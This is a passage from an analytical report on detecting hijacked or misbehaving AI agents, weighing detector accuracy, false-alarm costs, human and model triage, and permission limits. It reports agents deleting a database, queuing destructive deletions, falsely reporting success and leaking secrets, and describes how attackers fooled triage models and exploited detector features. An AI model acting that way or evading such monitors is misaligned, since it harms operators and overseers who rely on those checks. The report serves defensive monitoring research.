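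They concluded that nearly half of the attacks require a detector to model the sequence of actions. The full-text detector's score counts against this, because that detector ignores the order of the steps and still separated the attacks almost perfectly.

### Tools that are missing from the training data

Organisations often give their agents new tools, which causes problems for a detector that relies on tool names. Abbasi and colleagues measure this with tool coverage, the share of tool calls in the test data whose tool also appeared in the training data:

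```
tool coverage = calls to tools seen in training / all tool calls
```

Hiding the names of randomly chosen tools during the test lowered the coverage. At full coverage, the sequence detector ranked traces best and the behaviour detector worst. Their scores crossed when about half the tool names were hidden, and at zero coverage the order had reversed. The behaviour detector, which doesn't use tool names, still had an AUROC of 0.830, while the combined detector had fallen to 0.787 and the sequence detector to 0.674.

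The sequence detector's false alarm rate rose even more sharply, from 4.5% at full coverage to 73.7% at zero coverage. At zero coverage and a 2% attack rate, fewer than 3% of its alarms would be real attacks, even if it caught every attack.

The main cause was that the training traces contained no unknown tools. The sequence detector represents each tool as a list of numbers, which training adjusts, and uses one extra list for all unknown tools. With no examples of unknown tools, training never gave that list useful values. The combined detector had a similar problem. A trace made up entirely of new tools has a count of zero for every known tool, which was true of no training trace, and the detector's learned weights happened to make such a trace look suspicious.

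Hiding 20% of the tool names at random during training taught the sequence detector to handle unknown tools. Its false alarm rate then stayed between 5% and 7% at every level of coverage. Its AUROC rose slightly at full coverage but was still only 0.794 at zero coverage.

Thresholds can also fail when a detector is used in a new domain. The team trained the detectors on four of AgentDrift's domains and tested them on the fifth, web, which shared no tools with the others. The step-text detector, which has no fixed list of tools, still ranked web traces well, with an AUROC of 0.904, but its false alarm rate was 10.6%, compared with 0.1% in the main test.

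An operator could reset the threshold to restore the usual number of alarms without knowing which traces are attacks. With the threshold reset this way for a 2% attack rate, the sequence detector caught only 12% to 27% of the attacks.

The reversal in rankings may be less common outside AgentDrift, where the domains share no tools. In a similar test on AgentDojo, the combined detector didn't consistently perform worse than the behaviour detector.

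New tasks can make a detector less accurate even when the tools are the same. Zavrak trained a detector on tool names, a number computed from the arguments and the length of each response. Its AUROC was 0.898 when the training and test sessions shared tasks, but 0.640 when the test tasks were new. The detector had partly learned which tools go with which task. AgentDrift showed no such drop, probably because all the tasks in one of its domains use the same tools.

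Reading the tool arguments and responses raised Zavrak's AUROC on new tasks to 0.917. The best result, 0.975, came from classifiers that pool all the text in a session and ignore the order of steps. This counts against sequence methods, though most of the attacks in this data changed what the tools received or returned, not which tools the agent used. Also, all the attacked sessions came from one model and the harmless ones from eight, so the text classifiers may have partly recognised that model's style.

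### Tests on a second benchmark

A detector that has learned what a hijacking looks like should also work on another benchmark. Abbasi and colleagues trained their detectors on AgentDrift and tested them on AgentDojo. As a check, they also trained the same kinds of detector on some AgentDojo tasks and tested them on others. The table gives the AUROC for each test.

| Detector | AgentDrift only | Trained on AgentDrift, tested on AgentDojo | AgentDojo only |
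|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 0.830 | 0.482 | 0.741 |
| Combined | 0.879 | 0.473 | 0.797 |
| Sequence | 0.936 | 0.513 | 0.840 |
| Step text | 0.998 | 0.481 | 0.956 |
| Full text | 0.999 | 0.520 | 0.996 |

None of the detectors trained on AgentDrift did better than chance on AgentDojo. The combined detector flagged 22.5% of the hijacked runs and 22.4% of the harmless ones.

The last column shows that most of these detectors can learn to recognise AgentDojo's attacks, so the failure has to do with what they learned from AgentDrift. The two benchmarks differ in their tools, their attacks and their rules for labelling attacks, and the experiment can't show which difference mattered most. Only 7.5% of the tool calls in AgentDojo used a tool that also appears in AgentDrift.

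For the text detectors, much of the reason is that they had learned the benchmarks' wording. The language model that wrote AgentDrift used different phrases for different kinds of trace. "2026" appeared in 74% of the ordinary training traces but only 5% of the attacked ones, so the full-text detector treated it as strong evidence that a trace was harmless. Pinjari and Saint-Germain found that 29% of the planted instructions named an address at the same invented company, and that 75% of the hard negatives mentioned $5,000.

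Masking a few such words doesn't fix this. When Abbasi and colleagues removed all digits or replaced the names, the full-text detector's AUROC barely changed, because many other words also revealed the answer.

In AgentDojo, five fixed phrases used by the attacks appeared in 99.6% of the hijacked runs and none of the harmless ones. A search for those phrases had an AUROC of 0.998. But the phrases also appeared in 94.7% of the runs in which the attack failed, so the search detects attempted attacks whether or not they succeed. Attackers write part of what the agent reads, so they can also influence some of the features these detectors use.

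### A monitor that judges each action

The released monitor wasn't trained on either benchmark, and it did well on AgentDojo, with an AUROC of 0.930 on the open model and 0.934 on the commercial one. Its precision at a 2% attack rate varied much more:

| Model behind the monitor | AgentDojo | AgentDrift |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 9.6% | 7.3% |
| Commercial | 32.0% | 5.4% |

The commercial model wrongly flagged 3.8% of the harmless AgentDojo runs but 31.3% of the harmless AgentDrift traces, so neither figure is a good guide to how it would perform elsewhere. The 32.0% is also uncertain because it depends on about 15 false alarms among 392 harmless runs, and the true figure could plausibly be from 20% to 59%. Meta had tested the monitor's prompt on AgentDojo, which may have improved its results there. But the rule also counts the model's refusals to answer as alarms, and without them its false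 alarm rate would be 2.8%.

Longer sessions would raise the false alarm rate, because one flagged step flags the whole trace. Harmless AgentDrift traces have five or six steps, so the open model's false alarm rate of 22.1% per trace corresponds to about 4.5% per step if its errors are independent. A coding session averages roughly 100 tool calls, and at 4.5% per call, almost every session of that length would contain a false alarm.

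Failed attacks can also add many alarms. On AgentDojo, the open model flagged 21.2% of the runs in which an attack failed, and the commercial model flagged 6.3%. If an agent obeyed one planted instruction in 100, each successful hijacking would be accompanied by 99 failed attempts, which would set off about 21 alarms with the open model and six with the commercial one. An operator might want to know about failed attacks, but these alarms would still make the hijacked session harder to find.

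### Other detectors at the same attack rate

Other studies from 2026 look for different kinds of misbehaviour, mostly by reading content. *StepShield* (2026) tests detectors on coding agents that take harmful actions without any planted instructions. In its test set, where 8.1% of runs were bad, a language-model judge had a precision of 60% and a guard that matches fixed patterns had 9%.

*PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether a monitor can predict an unethical act from the harmless-looking steps before it. The researchers assumed that 8% of sequences would end in an unethical act, roughly the share of chatbot requests that are malicious. They acknowledge that this isn't the rate at which agents misbehave. Precision ranged from 35% for Gemma3-27B to 100% for GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.4 missed 31% of the sequences that ended in an unethical act. No model achieved at least 70% precision while missing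 at most 25% of these sequences, although a version of Qwen3-30B came close.

Agent failures are probably more common than attacks, but detectors of failures also lose precision when failures are rare. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, try to detect when customer-service agents leave a task unfinished without reporting an error. Their detector uses the agent's internal activations (the numbers a model computes as it runs), tool errors and the text of the conversation. Its precision was 98% on a test set where 87% of runs had failed. With the same threshold, precision would be 25% if 5% of runs failed and 6% if 1% did.

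They also tested methods much closer to command profiling. One learned which tool normally follows which and looked for transitions that hadn't occurred in successful runs, with an AUROC of 0.619. Another looked for repeated calls and scored 0.570. Simply counting the steps scored 0.716. Most of the failed agents had given up early and handed the customer to a human, so they had little chance to do anything in an unusual order.

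*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tests a detector for agents that wrongly report success. When it flagged 10% of runs, the detector caught 72% of these cases, and half of its flags were correct. The best language-model judge caught 13% with the same number of flags. The paper describes the detector as "a triage signal, not an autonomous monitor".

In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, Raghav (2026) had one agent press another for up to 20 rounds to reveal a secret, such as a password-like token. A classifier read the second agent's activations just before each response. It caught 31 of the 38 calls that leaked the secret, and 24% of the calls it flagged were real leaks.

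These studies use different base rates, so the next table shows precision recalculated at a base rate of 2%. The false alarm rates for PreAct-Bench and for false reports of success are calculated from the published precision.

| Detector | What it looks for | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Precision at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zavrak, best text classifier | Attacked session | 93% | 7.1% | 21% |
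| *StepShield*, language-model judge | Harmful coding run | 95% | 5.6% | 26% |
| *StepShield*, fixed patterns | Harmful coding run | 86% | 78% | 2% |
| *PreAct-Bench*, Gemma3-27B | Coming unethical act | 86% | 14% | 11% |
| *PreAct-Bench*, Qwen3-30B | Coming unethical act | 73% | 0.8% | 66% |
| Naagarajan and Streif | Unfinished task | 63% | 10% | 11% |
| *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* | False report of success | 72% | 5% | 21% |
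| Raghav | Leaking call | 82% | 5.5% | 23% |

By the same calculation, the uniqueness method from the 2001 experiment would have a precision of 36%, higher than all but one of these detectors. That doesn't make it a better detector, because the tasks are very different and its much stricter threshold let most of the masqueraders' blocks through. Most of the newer detectors catch a larger share of their targets but also raise several times as many false alarms.

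### False alarms that fall in the same sessions

Raghav's 24% precision needs little adjustment, because about 2% of the calls in the test leaked the secret. But another agent asked for the secret in every episode, and it succeeded in 43% of them. Leaks would presumably be much rarer in ordinary work, which would lower precision.

The study also shows that false alarms are more disruptive if each alarm stops the agent than if it sends one call to a reviewer. In episodes where the agent never gives in, the reviewer would have to check 5.5% of the calls. But 59% of these episodes contained at least one false alarm, which would be enough to stop the agent. A typical episode had 23 calls, so the figure would have been about 69% if false alarms had occurred independently at the intended rate of 5%. It was lower because the false alarms clustered in some episodes.

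Raghav then raised the threshold until only about one in twenty of these episodes contained a false alarm. At that setting, the classifier caught 10 of the 38 leaking episodes in time. Requiring a second, text-based detector to agree before stopping the agent didn't help, since the best such pair caught nine. The text detector missed most leaks on its own at such a strict threshold, so requiring agreement could only miss leaks that the classifier would have caught.

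## What does a false alarm cost, and when does the base rate bind?

The base rate binds when the detector's false alarm rate is too high for its alarms to be worth answering. Whether it is too high depends on the response as well as the detector. If 99% of alarms are false, cancelling a credential after every alarm would probably do more harm than good, but pausing an agent for a minute might still be worthwhile.

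### When an alarm is worth answering

Suppose an alarm has probability P of being real. Ignoring a real alarm costs C_miss, the loss that a response would have prevented, and responding to a false one costs C_false. Responding pays when:

```
P × C_miss > (1 − P) × C_false

P > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)
```

Suppose a missed hijacking costs $50,000. An automatic pause that costs $0.50 is then worthwhile if more than 0.001% of alarms are real, and a human review that costs $30 is worthwhile if more than 0.06% are. The threshold reaches 50%, around the level where Axelsson expected operators to lose faith in the alarms, only if a false alarm costs as much as a missed attack.

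Putting this minimum precision into the earlier formula for F gives the highest false alarm rate at which a response still pays:

```
highest F = p/(1 − p) × D × C_miss/C_false
```

Suppose a company's agents run 10,000 sessions a day, and an attacker hijacks one of them. A detector that catches 80% of hijackings and flags 1% of harmless sessions would raise about 100 false alarms and 0.8 true ones a day, a precision of 0.8%.

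| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Precision needed | Highest F | Does the base rate bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic pause | $0.50 | 0.001% | No limit | No |
| Human review | $30 | 0.06% | 13% | No |
| Revoking a credential that other work relies on | $20,000 | 29% | 0.02% | Yes |

The pause has no limit on false alarms, because even pausing every session would save money. The expected loss per session is $5, ten times the cost of a pause. The saving assumes that a further check recognises the hijacking while the agent waits, since a pause prevents nothing if the agent then carries on.

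The answers depend on the loss per hijacking and the base rate. If a hijacking cost only $500, human review would need 5.7% precision to break even, and the base rate would bind for review too. With a $50,000 loss, review costs more than it saves when attackers hijack fewer than about one session in 133,000. That rate is well within the earlier estimate of one in 17,000 to one in 100 million.

A company can make the same calculation before it buys a detector. *The Value of Intrusion Detection Systems in Information Technology Security Architecture* found that the detection and false alarm rates determine whether a firm gains from having one.

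### When reviewers run out first

Reviewing every alarm in this fleet would cost about $3,000 a day and prevent $40,000 of expected losses, but analysts need enough time to do it. In *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou describe working as entry-level analysts in a university's security operations centre. Eight real tickets took them between 9 and 18 minutes each by hand, with an average of 13. At that average, the fleet's 101 daily alarms would take 22 hours, which is full-time work for almost three people.

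With only one reviewer, the false alarm rate would have to be below about 0.4%, although the cost rule allows up to 13%. By that rule, the company should hire two more reviewers, but a manager sees their salaries every month and can only estimate the losses they prevent.

The workload hardly depends on the base rate. If attackers hijacked twice as many sessions, the detector would raise 101.6 alarms a day instead of 100.8. If the fleet grew tenfold, the detector would raise about 1,008 a day.

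Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, measured this effect in a simulation modelled on Google's published infrastructure, with a limit of ten false alarms a day. Fixed signatures found 73% of the attacks but raised 4,640 false alarms a day. When held to the limit, they found none. One of the better systems found 62% within the limit, but 32% when the number of people and the traffic grew tenfold, although the computing cost per event stayed about the same.

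Security centres receive more alarms than their staff can examine. At the supercomputing centre that Yang and colleagues studied, the network monitor raised between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, and about 0.01% were related to a successful attack. If the nine members of the security team had split even 24,000 alerts equally, they would have had about 11 seconds for each one in an eight-hour day. An automatic system handles some of the centre's alerts, for example by blocking an address.

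TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) reports similar pressure from a Ponemon Institute survey. The average organisation received 4,330 alerts a day and had seven people to handle them, who investigated 37%. That is about 229 alerts per person per day, or roughly two minutes each, which means many investigations must be brief or partly automated. A company that sells AI for security operations paid for the survey.

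Reviewers also make mistakes. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026) tested 12 security staff on real alarms. They made the right decision 83% of the time but rarely justified it correctly.

Mostly false alarms may also train analysts poorly. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* cites an experiment in which some people trained on alarms that were 52% real and others on alarms that were 12% real. When both groups then judged alarms that were 32% real, the group trained on 52% found more of the attacks and made fewer false accusations.

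### Adding a second check

The company could run a second check on only the sessions that the detector flags. Suppose this check forwards 90% of the real alarms and 2% of the false ones. The fleet's 100 false alarms would fall to 2 and its 0.8 real ones to 0.72, so precision would rise from 0.8% to about 26%. One reviewer could handle the remaining alarms in under an hour a day.

This works because each check multiplies the odds that an alarm is real:

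```
real alarms / false alarms = p/(1 − p) × D1/F1 × D2/F2
```

A flag from the detector multiplies the odds of an attack by 80 (0.8/0.01), and a flag from the second check multiplies them by another 45 (0.9/0.02). But D2 and F2 must be the second check's rates on sessions the detector has already flagged. Its rates on ordinary sessions are a good substitute only if the two checks make largely independent errors.

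Suppose both checks react to unusual work, such as the start of a new project. The second check might flag only 2% of all harmless sessions but half of those the first check wrongly flagged. That would leave 50 false alarms and 0.72 true ones, a precision of 1.4%. Overlap on real attacks does less harm, because a second check that detects the same hijackings as the first will discard fewer of them.

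The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode applies two checks in sequence. According to Anthropic, its quick first stage flagged 8.5% of ordinary tool calls and missed 6.6% of real overreach. The second stage reasons about each flagged call, which lowered the false alarm rate to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%, the figures given earlier. It therefore kept the flag on about 5% of the false alarms and 89% of the overreaching calls that reached it.

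The two stages see the same input apart from the final instruction, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. However, Anthropic measured the whole sequence, so the combined rates already include any overlap in errors. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly decided that the user had consented. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) doesn't clearly authorise overwriting the project's history. A third stage with the same input could easily make the same mistake, so adding one might not help much.

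A human reviewer isn't fully independent either. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, had 167 security analysts judge emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. Some analysts saw verdicts from Microsoft's AI agent, a few of which Bono had deliberately made wrong. When the agent labeled a malicious email harmless, 46% of the analysts who saw its verdict missed the attack, compared with 17% of those working without the agent. These rates would have been about the same if the analysts had judged independently of the agent.

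When the agent labelled a harmless email malicious, analysts agreed 54% of the time. Without the agent, 48% judged the same kind of email malicious. The difference could be due to chance, so the agent didn't clearly mislead them, but they still accepted about half of its false alarms.

The next table applies these results to the fleet's 100 false alarms and 0.8 real ones. It also includes Canale's test of a language model, Gemini 4, as a second check on security alerts. The checks were tested on different tasks, so the table shows how much the second check's quality matters, not how each would perform on hijacked agents.

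| Second check | Real alarms passed on | False alarms passed on | False alarms left per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical check | 90% | 2% | 2 | 26% |
| Second stage measured by Anthropic | 89% | 5% | 5 | 13% |
| Gemini 4 in Canale's simulation | 69% | 10% | 10 | 5% |
| Analysts in Bono's trial | 88% | 54% | 54 | 1.3% |

### Language models that sort alarms

Security centres have begun to use language models and other classifiers as second checks, and some report that these save analysts a lot of time. Bono, who works for Microsoft, tested an agent that the company sells. Analysts using the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, and about 83% of this gain came from skipping emails that the agent had judged harmless. The agent made no errors on the original emails. Bono estimates that the factor of 6.5 would fall to 5 if the agent's precision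 and detection rate were both 80%.

*Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes a longer trial of a classifier that predicts what Sophos' analysts would do with each alert. Over six months, it automatically closed 61% of about 3.1 million alerts. It wrongly closed an estimated 1.36% of the alerts that deserved investigation, based on human review of a sample of the closed alerts. In all but two cases, the underlying incident set off another alert that the system did not close.

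This is good evidence that automatic triage can save work without hiding many incidents. But removing 61% of the fleet's alarms would raise precision only from 0.8% to about 2%. An operator who needs 26% precision has to remove a much larger share of the alarms.

In Canale's simulation, more aggressive filtering by language models removed about 90% of the false alarms, but it removed every alert for 31% to 44% of the attacks that the detectors had found. Canale also had a model play an attacker who could edit details such as a command line and try again after each failure. Within eight attempts, the attacker got the smaller triage model to dismiss 56% of the 27 attacks that the model had correctly reported. Plausible excuses, such as a claim that an engineering team had authorised a debugger for an urgent fix, worked better than instructions to the model.

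Canale had better results after limiting what the model could dismiss. The highest-risk alerts went straight to analysts, and the model could close others only if it reported at least 90% confidence. In three simulated periods, false alarms fell from 17.8 to 5.8 a day and the model dismissed no detected attacks, but in three new periods it dismissed four. The full system also caught only 17% of attacks of types that its developers hadn't used for tuning, so most of those never reached the second check.

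A model's review costs far less than $30. In Canale's tests, each call cost less than a cent and took 0.9 to 6.1 seconds. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) reports about $0.11 and 12.7 seconds per alert for an agent that searches the logs before deciding. Of the alerts the agent dismissed, 99.3% were harmless. That figure is hard to interpret without the base rate, because dismissing every alert would give the same figure if 0.7% of alerts were attacks.

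Savings in human time are less certain. Elastic, which sells security software, reports that its own team cut a 30-minute investigation to less than 3 minutes. The team closes obvious false alarms with fixed database queries and sends only the rest to AI agents.

Banstola and colleagues report a time saving of about 40%, and the times for their eight tickets add up to a saving of 36%. Reviews with the agent took 56% less time than manual reviews on the four tickets they handled by hand first, but only 4% less on the four where they used the agent first. Familiarity with a ticket made the second review quicker, and eight tickets are too few to measure the agent's effect precisely.

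### Asking the user

The person who gave the agent its task usually knows best whether an unusual action is legitimate. But people readily approve what agents ask to do. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't show that users are careless.

A test with 1,053 paid participants gives better evidence. During a coding session, the researchers replaced one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the participants rejected it, while auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The participants may have been less careful in a test environment than they would be with their own files.

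People also became less careful as requests accumulated, rejecting about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Asking only after an alarm would mean far fewer requests, so people might answer more carefully. Users do examine some questions closely, rejecting 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval.

### Waiting for another signal

An operator can also wait for more alarms before acting. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* argues that acting on every alarm is expensive when few users are intruders, while ignoring every alarm makes the detector useless, and it derives how long to wait. The best policy is difficult to implement, so the paper also proposes a simpler one, which did better in simulations than acting after a fixed number of alarms.

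Suppose a detector flags half of a hijacked agent's blocks and 5% of a harmless agent's blocks. If alarms on successive blocks are independent, each one multiplies the odds of a hijacking by ten. If one session in 10,000 is hijacked, the probability of a hijacking rises to 0.1% after one alarm, 1% after two in a row and 9% after three. But if a harmless agent that has just raised a false alarm has a 50% chance of raising another on its next block, the second alarm adds no evidence.

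Different alarms can be more informative than repeats of the same one. In risk-based alerting, a reviewer sees a case only after enough suspicious signals build up around one user or machine. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a crashing PDF reader, a newly created user and heavy outgoing traffic. Each might not deserve a review on its own, but all three on the same computer within a day could mean that an attacker is stealing data. A harmless misconfiguration, by contrast, may trigger the same rule hundreds of times.

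Uetz and colleagues tested five such clues, including how many different rules fired close together and how rare each alert was. A weighted combination had an average AUROC of 0.92 across eight alert datasets, most of them from test networks, compared with 0.72 for sorting by severity. Better ranking would help a reviewer who can read only the first 37 alarms each day, but the AUROC doesn't show how many of those 37 would be real.

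Auto mode also counts signals, but it blocks each suspicious action as it counts. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, it stops the agent and turns to the user. At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent would reach 20 blocks from false alarms alone after about 5,000 checked calls. In the harsher test that BestHub summarises, the classifier wrongly blocked 19.8% of harmless actions. At that rate, an agent would reach 20 blocks after about 100 calls.

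### When the response comes too late

Waiting for evidence gives an attack more time, and damage can happen quickly. One request deleted the PocketOS database in nine seconds. An agent that runs a command every five seconds takes about eight minutes to fill a block of 100, so waiting for three alarms takes at least 25 minutes. A person then has to respond, and analysts at Sophos typically took between 1 and 16 minutes to sort an alert.

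Human attackers can also be quick. In an attack that Yang and colleagues reconstructed, an intruder got into a database server at 03:42 and had started downloading files to it by 03:44.

The cost rule can include this delay. Let L be the whole loss and s the share of it that a response can still prevent:

```
P > C_false / (C_false + s × L)
```

If an intruder needs ten hours to copy an archive and a reviewer stops him after one, s is about 0.9. A $30 review then needs 0.07% precision to break even, instead of 0.06%. If the agent has already destroyed the data beyond recovery, s is zero, and the review isn't worth $30 at any precision unless it could bring some other benefit, such as stopping the next deletion.

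In the PocketOS case, then, a detector that waits for 100 commands is limited by delay, not by the rarity of attacks, so the check has to happen before the action runs. Anthropic reports that Claude once tried to shut down processes on about 2,000 pods (groups of running programs) and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of processors. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran.

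### Comparing the responses

The costs below are rough assumptions, except where they repeat the earlier example.

| Response | Takes effect | Cost of a false alarm | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log the alarm | At once | Almost nothing | Help a later investigation, but prevent nothing by itself |
| Pause and check automatically | In seconds | About $0.50 | Stop the next action while a second check runs |
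| Ask the user | In a minute, or hours if the user is away | About $2, plus the waiting time | Settle whether the user wanted the action |
| Revoke the credential | In seconds to minutes | $500 for one job, $20,000 if many depend on it | Stop further use of the credential, including by a thief |

The longer an interruption lasts, the more work is lost. If an agent stops at two in the morning and waits for its user until eight, the company loses six hours of the agent's work. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times as long between interruptions in auto mode as under the previous default.

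Revoking a key can stop harmless work as well as an attack, because several people and programs may share it. Security teams are therefore wary of automatic responses. Alahmadi and colleagues describe the 2013 theft of credit card data from the American retailer Target. Its security software detected the malware and could have deleted it automatically, but staff had switched that function off. They say this isn't unusual, because most security centres have learned from false alarms to avoid automatic decisions that could disrupt business.

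An operator can start with a cheap response and move to a more expensive one as the evidence grows. In the fleet example, the first alarm has a precision of 0.8%, which is enough to justify a pause but below the 1% needed for a $500 revocation. The hypothetical second check raises precision to 26%. That is well above the threshold for the $500 revocation but below the 29% needed for the $20,000 one, so a person should review the alarm before the more expensive revocation.

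Pausing the agent limits the damage while the second check runs, but a paused agent issues no new commands, so the check can't use a profile that needs another 100 of them. It has to use evidence that already exists, such as what the user asked for and what the next action would do.

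## Would another kind of detection suit agents better?

For most agents, limits on what an agent may do in a task would probably work better than a profile of the user. A limit can stop a single action, while a profile needs a block of commands and an agent with steady habits. But limits can't catch harm done with permitted actions. Researchers have also profiled programs instead of people, and planted decoys for intruders to find. Each of these methods detects some things a user profile would miss.

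### Profiles of programs

To open a file or send data, a program must make a request, known as a system call, to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Examples are `open`, `read` and `close`. Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues built profiles from short sequences of these calls in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (1996). They studied programs that run with superuser permissions, such as the mail program `sendmail`, because these can do the most damage and have a limited range of behaviour.

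Their method records which calls follow which at short distances. Suppose a normal run makes these calls:

```
open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close
```

If the method pairs each call with each of the next three, this run contains 18 pairs, such as `read` one place after `open`. If a later run has `open` instead of `mmap` in fourth place, four of its 18 pairs are missing from the profile, a mismatch of 22%.

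Forrest and colleagues built the `sendmail` profile from 112 test messages, which produced more than 1.5 million system calls. The profile needed only about 1,500 entries, and almost nothing new appeared after the first 3,000 calls. Other programs differed from it on roughly 5% to 32% of pairs, while successful attacks on `sendmail` differed on 0.3% to 4.2%. A harmless mail-forwarding loop between two accounts differed on 1.8%, so a threshold low enough to catch every attack would also have flagged the loop.

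*Detecting Intrusions Using System Calls* (Warrender, Forrest and Pearlmutter, 1999) tested the idea on programs in everyday use. The simplest detector stored every sequence of six system calls from normal runs, then counted how many of the latest 20 sequences were new. Its average detection rate was 96.9%, and it missed only two recordings of a tampered login program. A much more complex statistical model, which took about two months to train on the largest data set, did no better at detection.

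One of these detectors nearly met Axelsson's requirement of one false alarm in 100,000 events. But Warrender and colleagues counted each decision about a short stretch of calls separately. Their `sendmail` test data contained 35.6 million calls from about 58,000 runs, so one false alarm per 100,000 calls would mean about 356 false alarms, or one for every 160 runs.

The false alarm rates also varied by orders of magnitude from program to program. `sendmail`, the largest and most complicated, had one of the highest. The printing program `lpr` raised more false alarms at a university that had recorded it for fifteen months than at one that had done so for two weeks. Warrender and colleagues suspect that the network and the users' behaviour had changed more over the longer period, which would mean that even a program's profile depends partly on the people who use it.

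### Is an agent more like a program or a user?

Forrest and colleagues argue that programs behave regularly because their code rarely changes and makes system calls at fixed places. An agent's harness is such a program, so its own calls may be quite regular. But the model chooses new commands for each task and often writes new scripts, which run as separate processes. A profile of the harness alone would miss those processes, and a profile of everything the harness starts would have to cover whatever code the model might write.

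Attacks on agents also work differently. In one of the 1990s attacks, an overlong error message overwrote part of `sendmail` with the attacker's own code, so the program began to do things it wasn't written to do. When an agent follows planted instructions, the harness, the shell and `cat` all run unaltered, and only the model's choice of file is different. The 1996 method ignores arguments, so it can't distinguish `cat` reading a secret key from `cat` reading source code.

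Forrest and colleagues expected most successful intruders to start a new process, which would stand out in `sendmail`. It would stand out less in a coding agent, which starts new processes all the time. Forrest and colleagues also expected their method to miss an intruder using another user's account, and suggested user profiles for that case.

An agent with a fixed workflow is closer to a traditional program. TraceAegis, the detector that learns which orders of tool calls are normal, was tested at a technology company on an agent that looks for software vulnerabilities in five stages. In one attack, hidden text in a configuration file made the agent write its report before it had verified the findings. Liu and colleagues report that TraceAegis caught 132 of 140 attacks (94%) that disturbed the agent's normal sequence. This result doesn't show how often the rules would flag harmless runs.

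System calls can still be useful for general agents if the detector uses more than their order. In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded 4,047 agent sessions, averaging about 3,500 system-call events each, along with the agent's transcript and the list of tools available to it. They compared ten detectors given the system calls, the transcript and tool list, or both. The table shows the average AUROC for three kinds of attack.

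| Attack | System calls | Transcript and tools | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct reading of credentials | 0.882 | 0.876 | 0.978 |
| Secret copying of credentials to a log | 0.976 | 0.586 | 0.970 |
| Manipulation through retrieved text | 0.703 | 0.906 | 0.927 |

The second attack barely shows in the transcript because the agent never mentions reading or copying the credentials. The third changes the transcript but leaves no distinctive trace in the system calls.

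These results don't show that a profile of normal system calls would work for agents, because most of the detectors learned from labelled attacks. Models that used the raw sequence of calls, the closest to the 1996 method, did worse than those that used counts and ratios. The typical harmless session matched the typical malicious one on the most useful measurements, and only the more extreme sessions differed. A widely used rule set for detecting server attacks had an AUROC of about 0.57, which is close to chance.

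The harness affected the results too. One detector's AUROC fell to 0.662 on sessions from a different model and harness. King and colleagues traced the drop to a count of files in the temporary folder. Claude Code, the harness in the training data, always writes files there, but the other harness often doesn't.

### Stating what a task may do

A specification lists what a program or task may do, and a monitor flags or blocks everything else. Forrest and colleagues describe an early version by Ko, Fink and Levitt, who formally specified the system calls that a privileged program could make, including their arguments. The arguments can determine whether a call is harmful. For example, one attack made `sendmail` append text to a system file, which could give the attacker superuser access. A rule that `sendmail` may write only to mailboxes and its own queue would block this without any record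 of normal behaviour.

An agent's credential can serve as a specification. Suppose Alice asks an agent to fix a failing test, and the authorization server issues a token for that task, for example through the token exchange described earlier:

```
service:   the company's code host
actions:   read and change the "upload" project
expires:   in one hour
```

If the agent tries to use this token to delete another project, the code host checks the token's permissions and refuses the request. This check needs no training data or threshold, whereas a profile would have to estimate how unusual the deletion was for Alice. The host refuses the request whether it came from a thief, a hijacked agent or an overeager one. The rarity of attacks doesn't weaken the check, because nobody has to work out whether the request was an attack.

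The token's short life limits how long a thief can use it. If both are stolen when new, a 90-day key works 2,160 times as long as a one-hour token.

Such a token helps only if the agent can't reach a more powerful credential. A narrow token for the PocketOS agent's task wouldn't have saved the database if the more powerful token had still been in the code. An agent that runs in Alice's shell session also has all her permissions on that computer, whatever its token allows.

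Treating each refusal as a sign of an attack would bring back the base-rate problem. Harmless agents often run into limits and try again, as Codex did when security software blocked its downloads. If analysts had to investigate every refusal, most of their work would probably involve harmless agents.

Limits also miss harm done through permitted actions. An agent that pays invoices must be able to make payments, so its token may also permit a payment to an attacker's account. *Securing Agentic AI* (2026) adds that a series of individually permitted actions can break a rule even when no attacker is involved. For example, an agent may be allowed to read customer records and to send email, but not to email those records to an outsider.

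### Who writes the limits?

A mail program does the same job for years, but an agent may need different permissions for every request. Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Sentry*, compare three ways of setting them:

- **CaMeL** works out from the user's request which steps the task needs and where data may go.
- **Progent** enforces rules that people write for each agent, sometimes with help from a language model.
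- **Agent-Sentry**, their own system, learns the limits from records of past runs.

Agent-Sentry records where each argument came from, such as the user's request, a trusted source like the contact list, or an untrusted one like incoming email. A classifier uses this record and the sequence of actions to allow the next action, block it or mark it as unclear. The system allows an unclear action if its important values are familiar and come from trusted sources. A language model compares the rest, about 3% of all actions, with the user's request.

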